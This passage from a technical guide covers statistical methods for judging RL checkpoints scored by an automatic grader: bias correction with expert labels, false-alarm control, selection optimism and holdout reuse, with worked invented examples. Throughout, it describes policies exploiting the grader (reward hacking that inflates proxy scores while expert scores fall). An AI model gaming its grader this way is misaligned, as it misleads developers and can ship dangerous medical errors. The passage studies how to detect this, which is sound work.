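1. The developer samples 5,000 outputs from the checkpoint, and the grader scores them all. The average is 0.75.
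2. Experts grade a random 250 of them without seeing the grader's scores.
3. For each of the 250, the developer subtracts the expert score from the grader's score. The average error is 0.12.
4. The developer subtracts this error from the grader's average, which gives an estimated expert score of 0.75 − 0.12 = 0.63.

With $g$ for a grader score, $e$ for an expert score, N outputs graded automatically and n graded by experts, the estimate and its standard error are

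$$\hat{E} = \bar{g}_N - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - e_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_g^2}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

where $s_g$ is the standard deviation of the grader's scores and $s_d$ that of its errors. If these are 0.20 and 0.15, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.20^2/5000 + 0.15^2/250}$, or about 0.010, and the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.65. (The formula treats the two samples as separate, but the overlap makes little difference here.)

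If expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 250 expert grades alone would have a standard error of 0.016. Matching the method's 0.010 with experts alone would take about 640 graded outputs. At ten minutes per output, the method saves about 65 hours of expert time. More automatic grading would barely reduce the standard error, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 250 errors. With 50,000 automatic scores, the standard error would still be 0.0095.

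### When the grader stops helping

The method removes the grader's average error, however large, but works poorly if the errors vary a lot between outputs. The table differs from the invented case only in the variability of the errors. The last two columns give the number of expert-graded outputs needed for the same precision without the grader.

| Standard deviation of errors | Correlation of grader and expert scores | Standard error | Equivalent expert grades | Same, with a tuned weight |
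|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.007 | 1,300 | 1,350 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 640 | 640 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.016 | 240 | 295 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 170 | 254 |

In the last two rows, the basic method is worse than ignoring the grader and averaging the 250 expert grades. A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight w:

$$\hat{E}_w = \bar{e}_n + w\,(\bar{g}_N - \bar{g}_n)$$

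Setting w = 1 gives the basic method, and setting w = 0 gives the expert average. The best weight shrinks towards zero as the correlation between grader and expert falls. Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no verdicts and large samples, no other unbiased combination of the two kinds of label is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof that even the tuned version can't increase the effective sample size by more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, which gives a gain of about 1.5 times. Many judges may not reach that r². On one set of human preferences, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that PPI++ was only marginally better than using human labels alone, because the AI's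 preferences correlated weakly with people's.

How much the grader's errors vary depends on how many outputs exploit it. Suppose one trick adds 0.5 to an output's grader score and nothing to its expert score, and the grader makes no other errors. The standard deviation of the errors is 0.11 when 5% of outputs use the trick and 0.25 when half do. It falls to zero when all do, because every output then has the same error, which is easy to subtract. The developer therefore needs the most expert grades while an exploit is spreading, which is also when deciding whether to stop training is most urgent.

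The automatic scores can come from a separate reference judge instead of the training grader. If the judge's scores correlate better with experts' scores, it could save enough expert time to justify the cost of running it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of expert labels, and warns that treating automatic labels as expert labels leads to samples that are too small.

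### A new correction at each checkpoint

Measuring the grader's error once and subtracting it at every later checkpoint can hide a decline, because the error can grow during training. Suppose the grader's average score in the example rises from 0.75 to 0.80 by the next checkpoint, while its average error rises from 0.12 to 0.20. The expert score has fallen from 0.63 to 0.60. A developer who still subtracted 0.12 would get 0.68 and conclude that the policy had improved by 5 points.

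Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, demonstrates this kind of mistake on real data, although with two different models rather than two checkpoints. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions whose correct answers were known. The correction he tested on shared labels is an older one, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It takes the equation from constant error rates to proxy reward and solves it for the true score:

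$$E = \frac{G - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

When the judge is poor, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With error rates shared between the models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind under one judge and 22 points behind under another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead under both judges but overstated its lead at about 14 points, so even the better method was unreliable with judges this poor.

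Two checkpoints of one run are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so a shared correction would probably do less damage. But overcredit can grow within a run too, so each checkpoint still needs its own correction, which takes more expert time. With 250 expert grades at each checkpoint and a standard error of 0.010 for each score, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.014 if the samples are independent. The developer would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4 points, or a somewhat smaller fall if experts graded the same prompts at both checkpoints.

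### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%. If a developer checks a healthy run at ten checkpoints, halts at the first alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 checks, it is 92%. Comparing every checkpoint with the same early one makes the checks partly dependent, which lowers these figures, but the chance still grows with each check.

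Alpha spending, a method from clinical trials, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run and divides that limit among the checks. With a limit of 5% and ten planned checks, each could use 0.5%, so a one-sided alarm would require a decline of 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.64. A developer who expects trouble late in a run of eight checks could divide the 5% unequally, with 0.25% for each of the first four and 1% for each of the last four. If the number of checks is unknown, each could use half of what remains. The total chance of a false alarm never exceeds the limit, even if the checks are dependent, as long as the developer fixes the schedule before seeing the results.

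A confidence sequence gives an interval at every check, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all the intervals contain their true values. The developer can therefore check as often as necessary, without a schedule, and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) used confidence sequences to monitor models after release.

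Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added prediction-powered inference to this method. Their monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on harm exceeds the upper bound on the model's original harm by more than a set tolerance. In one test, they collected one true label and 15 automatic ones at each step, and gave a small model harder questions from step 200 on. The model's error rate passed the limit at step 280. The guarantee against false alarms held, but the alarm came only at about step 500, more than 200 true labels later. With true labels alone, it came at about step 530, so the automatic labels saved only about 30 true ones.

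The monitor also tracks average harm over all the checks so far. If harm is 5% at eight checkpoints and then 20% at the next two, the average is 8%, and a monitor with a 10% limit would not raise an alarm. This makes the method a poor fit for a training run, where the latest checkpoint matters most. Alpha spending with a new sample at each checkpoint avoids the problem.

### Proof of harm and proof of safety

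In this invented example, harm is the share of answers in which experts find a dangerous error, and the developer's limit is 10%. Experts grade 300 answers at each of five planned checks. Each interval allows a 0.5% chance of error on each side, which adds up to 2.5% per side over the five checks.

| Step | Estimated harm | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| 200 | 8% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
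| 300 | 13% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| 400 | 16% | 10.5% | 21.5% |

A rule that halts training only when the lower bound passes 10% stops the run at step 400. If true harm never exceeded 10%, this rule would halt the run by mistake at most about 2.5% of the time. But it lets training continue at step 300, when harm is probably already too high. Fewer expert grades would widen the interval and delay the halt, so a developer who spends less on checking would halt runs less often.

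Under the opposite rule, training continues only when the upper bound is below 10%. It therefore continues at step 100 but stops at step 200, even though estimated harm is then only 8%. To continue with an estimate of 8%, the developer would need about 1,220 graded answers to bring the upper bound down to 10%. Rare dangers are even harder to rule out. If experts find no dangerous error in 100 answers, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%.

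The first rule is reasonable for halting a training run, but the second is better for a release, because a release exposes users to any mistake. At steps 200 and 300, the interval includes 10%, so the data establish neither harm nor safety. It makes sense to collect more expert grades before deciding, and to count this as an additional check when dividing up the false-alarm limit.

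## Choosing a checkpoint from noisy estimates

After a round of regrading, a developer must choose a checkpoint using an expert score and an interval for each. The checkpoint with the highest score may be a good choice, but its score is probably too high. Every measured score is the true score plus an error, and the highest score is usually the highest partly because its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Selection optimism is the expected amount by which the chosen checkpoint's measured score exceeds its true score.

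### How large the overstatement is

Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true expert score of 60, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top checkpoint's measured score averages 60 + 1.42 × 2.5, or about 63.6. This overstates its true score by 3.6 points.

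The overstatement is smaller if experts grade answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint. An unusually hard set of prompts then lowers all eight scores together, and an error that all the checkpoints share can't change which one wins. For K equally good checkpoints,

$$\text{optimism} = \kappa_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where σ is the standard error of each score, ρ is the correlation between the errors, and $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three, 1.42 for eight, 1.87 for twenty). With a correlation of 0.6, the part of the error that can affect the choice is 2.5 × √0.4, or 1.58 points, and the optimism is about 2.3 points.

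A developer who doesn't know the correlation can use a resampling method from Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?* They designed it for leaderboards of models, but it would work the same way for checkpoints:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, from those the experts graded, taking fewer than the full number.
2. Find the top checkpoint on this sample, and subtract its score on all the prompts from its score on the sample.
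3. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the number of prompts in each sample and N is the full number.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, the method estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The team also tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing the top model on half the tasks and checking its score on the other half. The correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Its theory assumes many tasks, so the correction would be rougher with a few dozen expert-graded prompts.

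### Optimism and regret

Optimism is an error in the reported score, while regret is the true score of the best checkpoint minus that of the chosen one. If eight checkpoints are equally good, regret is zero whichever one the developer picks, even though the winner's reported score is 3.6 points too high.

A model by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, covers options that really do differ. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best, but the arithmetic carries over. Let s be the standard deviation of the true scores, and e the part of the error that the checkpoints don't share. If both follow normal distributions, then

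$$\text{optimism} = \kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{regret} = \kappa_K\left(s - \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\right)$$

The first formula is Hu and Tang's, and the second follows from the same model. The table applies them to eight checkpoints with e = 1.58.

| Spread of true scores, s | Optimism | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

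Regret is largest when the real differences between checkpoints are about as large as the noise. A wrong choice does little harm when the differences are much smaller than that, and the developer rarely makes one when they are much larger. These figures are only a guide, because checkpoints from one run lie along a curve and are not random draws.

A developer can choose the best checkpoint and still report too high a score. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are two standard errors apart. The decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.21 standard errors. This overestimate matters most when the score has to meet a fixed threshold, such as a minimum for release.

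### What selection gains in practice

The closest study of checkpoint selection in language models suggests that much of the apparent gain can come from scoring a checkpoint on the same questions used to pick it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) analyzed 75 completed runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 points more accurate than the worst. Chang, Zhang and Wu used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

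In 60 mathematics runs, checkpoints chosen using about 310 validation questions were 0.32 points more accurate on separate test questions than those chosen using 32. Even with the larger set, the chosen checkpoints were on average only 0.01 points more accurate than the final ones, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

Developers should not assume that they should ship the last checkpoint of a rubric-trained run. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, rubric training gives the policy a grader to exploit. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the reference judge recorded a decline so steep that even a small sample would rule out the final checkpoint. Choosing between two checkpoints near the peak is closer to the problem Chang and colleagues studied.

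A small sample is sometimes enough to choose a checkpoint. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) selected checkpoints on 64 prompts and checked the choices against many more answers to 64 other prompts. Of the 72 selections, 71 matched the checkpoint that scored best in the larger evaluation. But in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small-budget reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) describes a ranking that changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. Without an estimate of the noise, a developer can't tell whether a sample is large enough.

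### Choosing the smallest divergence

Selection also distorts the measured gap between the grader's score and the experts' when a developer picks the checkpoint where that gap is smallest. If the true gap is 10 points at all eight checkpoints and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2.5, the smallest measured gap will average about 6.4 points. The smallest gap and the highest expert score are also not independent evidence for a checkpoint, because one lucky set of expert grades improves both.

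The larger problem is that the gap usually grows during training, so this rule tends to select a checkpoint that has learned little. In the earlier three-checkpoint example, it would choose the first, which scored 5 points below the second. More expert labels would only make the rule choose the undertrained checkpoint more consistently.

Chang and colleagues found something similar with validation loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts reference answers. Checkpoints with the lowest loss were on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final one, so choosing the lowest loss reduced accuracy by selecting checkpoints that were too early. The result is only an analogy, because validation loss does not measure the gap between grader and experts, but it shows that a model can fit one measure most closely before it performs best.

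### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Effect on optimism | Effect on regret | Extra expert grades | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth neighboring checkpoints | Reduces it | Usually reduces it | None | Hides a short peak |
| Shrink toward the common mean | Reduces it | None if all scores are equally noisy | None | Misjudges the real spread |
| Shrink toward a fitted curve | Reduces it | Usually reduces it | None | Uses the wrong curve |
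| One-standard-error rule | Reduces it somewhat | May increase it slightly | None | Gives up a real gain |
| Narrow the field first | Reduces it | Reduces it if the best checkpoint survives | None, but needs a cheap screen | Drops the best checkpoint |
| Confirm on fresh prompts | Removes it from the final report | None unless the runner-up is graded too | A few hundred | Sample is too small to settle the question |

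**Smoothing** replaces each checkpoint's score with the average of its own score and its neighbors'. Averaging three scores with independent errors cuts the standard error from 2.5 to 1.4 points. Averaging can't remove errors that all three share. It also lowers real peaks. If the true scores are 58, 62 and 59, the smoothed score at the peak is 59.7 even without noise. The method therefore suits checkpoints saved close together, where true scores change little. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averaged neighboring checkpoints when using small models to predict which of two larger models would be better. Averaging raised the accuracy of these predictions by 2.4% over 30 tasks and helped on 28 of the tasks.

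**Shrinkage** moves each score toward the average of all the checkpoints:

$$\tilde{E}_i = \bar{E} + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(E_i - \bar{E})$$

The developer can estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the measured scores. When Hu and Tang selected the best rewrite on 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages differed from their advantages on held-out questions by an average of 5.0 points. Shrinkage reduced the difference to within 0.6 points, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

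Shrinking scores toward their common mean preserves the order of the checkpoints if every score is equally noisy, but can change it if some checkpoints have fewer expert grades than others. Suppose the average is 60, the true scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the errors are independent. A score of 66 with a standard error of 5 shrinks to 60.8, while a score of 64 with a standard error of 1.25 shrinks only to 62.9. Shrinking toward a curve fitted through all the checkpoints can also change the order, because a score that stands out from its neighbors moves further.

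**The one-standard-error rule** comes from work on regression trees in the 1980s. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes finding the best score and its standard error, then choosing a simpler model whose score is within one standard error of the best. For checkpoints, the analyst can choose the earliest one within that range, because it has had the least time to learn exploits that the experts might miss.

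The original rule ignores the correlation between the scores of candidates tested on the same data. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, found that it chose models that were much too simple, and adopted a version that allows for this correlation. For checkpoints, the developer should use the standard error of the paired difference between each checkpoint and the best one. If the correlation exceeds 0.5, this is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so fewer early checkpoints qualify.

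*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a similar rule in practice. The team planned to take the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to pass checks on translation, tool use, identity and responses to people in crisis. No checkpoint passed them all, so the team waived one identity question, on which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, and chose step 700. Because the team had written the rule down, readers can see which requirement it waived.

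**Narrowing the field** lets the developer collect more expert grades for each remaining checkpoint. Suppose 100 grades per checkpoint give a standard error of 2.5 points, and the budget is 800 grades. If the developer splits them evenly among eight equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the top score overstates that checkpoint's quality by an average of 3.6 points. If a cheaper measure first reduces the field to three, each checkpoint gets about 267 grades, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and this optimism falls to 1.3 points.

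A reference judge could screen the checkpoints, preferably with a generous cutoff. Proxy reward is a poor screen because it favors the latest checkpoints. *PragReST* (2026) chose among GRPO checkpoints by applying the same judge that had supplied the training reward to held-out questions, but a policy can still exploit that judge's errors on new questions.

**Fresh confirmation** starts after the developer has chosen a checkpoint. Experts grade it on prompts that weren't used to select it, so selection doesn't inflate the new score. Hu and Tang checked the total gain this way, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions. That removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to verify a gain of a few points.

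Splitting the existing prompts into a selection half and a confirmation half saves money but makes both steps less reliable. Hu and Tang tested a similar rule at every decision in a loop that revises instructions. With 16 questions in total, the final instructions scored 1.6 points lower than when the loop kept the best version, though that difference could be due to chance.

An alternative is to split the prompts many times. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fixes a shortlist, uses one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages over the splits. In its main setting, a candidate that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The result is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, but a developer who will ship one checkpoint needs that checkpoint's score.

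### Reusing the same prompts

A confirmation set loses its value once its results start to guide decisions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the common ways people reuse held-out data. If a team grades a checkpoint, rewrites the rubric in response, trains again and grades the new policy on the same prompts, the new score partly reflects what the team learned about those prompts.

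Scoring more checkpoints increases the error less when the choice of checkpoints doesn't depend on earlier scores. With 300 independent prompts and eight such checkpoints, a standard worst-case bound puts every measured score within 9.8 points of its true value with 95% probability. With 80 checkpoints, the bound is 11.6 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions in which contestants see each score before making their next submission. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard then grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so ten times as many submissions could make the error about three times as large.

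Their solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, contestants see the old score again and learn little from small, chance differences. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that, and otherwise it returns a figure with random noise added. Both methods' guarantees are loose with only a few hundred expert-graded prompts, but a laboratory can follow the same principle. Someone outside the training team could keep the confirmation prompts and report only whether the finalist passed.

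A margin also protects a team that replaces its current best checkpoint whenever a new one scores higher. Suppose the new checkpoint is really 2.5 points worse and the comparison has a standard error of 2.5 points. The new checkpoint will still score higher by chance about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang's formula implies that, in those cases, the comparison overestimates the new checkpoint's performance relative to the current best by an average of 3.8 points.

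In their experiments, after up to 20 rounds of rewriting, the final instruction's score on a reused set of 16 questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Regrading eight checkpoints involves fewer decisions, so it should inflate scores less, but a team that runs many training cycles on the same prompts could approach the conditions of these experiments.

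### Variation between training runs

Training also adds noise. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds train on prompts in a different order and sample different answers, so they produce different policies. Collecting more expert labels makes each policy's score more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

Yang and colleagues' two dropout runs with the same settings had late averages about 3 points apart. If that pair is typical, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, but one pair is very little evidence, and part of the difference is evaluation noise. The table compares two training recipes, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and 25 points between answers.

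| Runs per recipe | Expert grades per run | Total expert grades | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 800 | 2.3 |

Four runs of each recipe with 100 grades per run give a more precise comparison than one run of each with 10,000 grades. They also need far fewer expert grades, but four times as much training compute.

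A developer choosing among saved checkpoints from one run doesn't need to train with more seeds to judge them, because the seed's effects are already part of each policy. Other seeds matter for claims about future runs, such as a claim that training should stop at step 400. Runs with other seeds can also supply more candidates, but choosing among more candidates makes the winner's estimated score more optimistic. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the optimism rises from 3.6 points with eight checkpoints from one run to 4.9 points with 24 from three runs.

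### One run from screening to release

In this invented medical run, the developer saves eight checkpoints. The grader scores each checkpoint's answers to the same 2,000 prompts, and experts grade the answers to 64 of those prompts. The developer uses the expert grades to correct the grader's average for each checkpoint, which leaves a standard error of about 2.5 points. The errors have a correlation of 0.6 across checkpoints. Severe overcredit is overcredit on a safety-critical criterion.

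| Step | Proxy reward | Corrected expert score (95% interval) | Agreement | Answers with severe overcredit, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 54 (49–59) | 88 | 1 |
| 200 | 63 | 58 (53–63) | 87 | 1 |
| 300 | 69 | 62 (57–67) | 85 | 1 |
| 400 | 74 | 63 (58–68) | 83 | 2 |
| 500 | 78 | 65 (60–70) | 81 | 5 |
| 600 | 81 | 62 (57–67) | 77 | 8 |
| 700 | 84 | 60 (55–65) | 72 | 11 |
| 800 | 86 | 57 (52–62) | 69 | 14 |

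Step 500 has the highest expert score. Choosing by proxy reward would mean shipping step 800, which is probably 8 points lower on expert score and has by far the most severe overcredit. Choosing by agreement, or by the smallest gap between proxy reward and expert score, would mean shipping step 100, which makes few dangerous errors but has learned the least.

The developer wrote the selection rule before seeing these results. A checkpoint makes the shortlist if its expert score is within two standard errors of the best and at most 10% of its answers have severe overcredit. The standard error of a paired difference is √(2 × 2.5² × 0.4), or 2.2 points, so the expert score must be at least 60.5. Steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 score high enough, but step 600 has too much severe overcredit. Step 400 is the finalist because it is the earliest shortlisted checkpoint within one standard error of the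 best score.

The developer also checks how much of step 500's lead is likely to be real. Shrinking toward the common mean lowers step 500's score from 65 to about 64.1. A quadratic curve fitted to all eight scores gives 63.4 at step 400 and 63.8 at step 500, which reduces the lead from 2 points to 0.4.

The developer freezes step 400 as the finalist and keeps step 500 for comparison. Experts grade both on 400 new prompts without knowing which policy produced each answer. This time they measure the share of answers that fail a safety-critical criterion, whether or not the grader flagged the failure. The release rule requires the 95% upper bound on that share to be below 5%.

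| | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert score on new prompts | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| Answers with a dangerous error, of 400 | 10 | 26 |
| Share of answers with a dangerous error | 2.5% | 6.5% |

Step 500's score has fallen by 1.9 points since screening, and its lead has shrunk to 0.5 points. If the standard deviation across answers is 25 points and the correlation is still 0.6, the interval for that lead runs from −1.7 to +2.7 points. Step 400 passes the limit on dangerous errors because the upper bound on its rate is about 4.2%. Step 500 fails because even its estimated rate is above the limit.

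The experts also compare step 400's full answers with the initial model's on 100 of the new prompts, to catch any decline that the rubric misses. They prefer step 400's on 68, which gives an interval of 59% to 77%. The developer releases step 400 and reports its expert score as 62.6, give or take 2.5 points. At ten minutes per grade, the 1,312 expert grades took about 219 hours, not counting the 100 comparisons.

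If step 400 had failed, the developer could not have treated the same 400 prompts as new when testing step 300. To release step 300, the developer would have needed either new prompts or a plan, written in advance, that divided the permitted error between the two tests.
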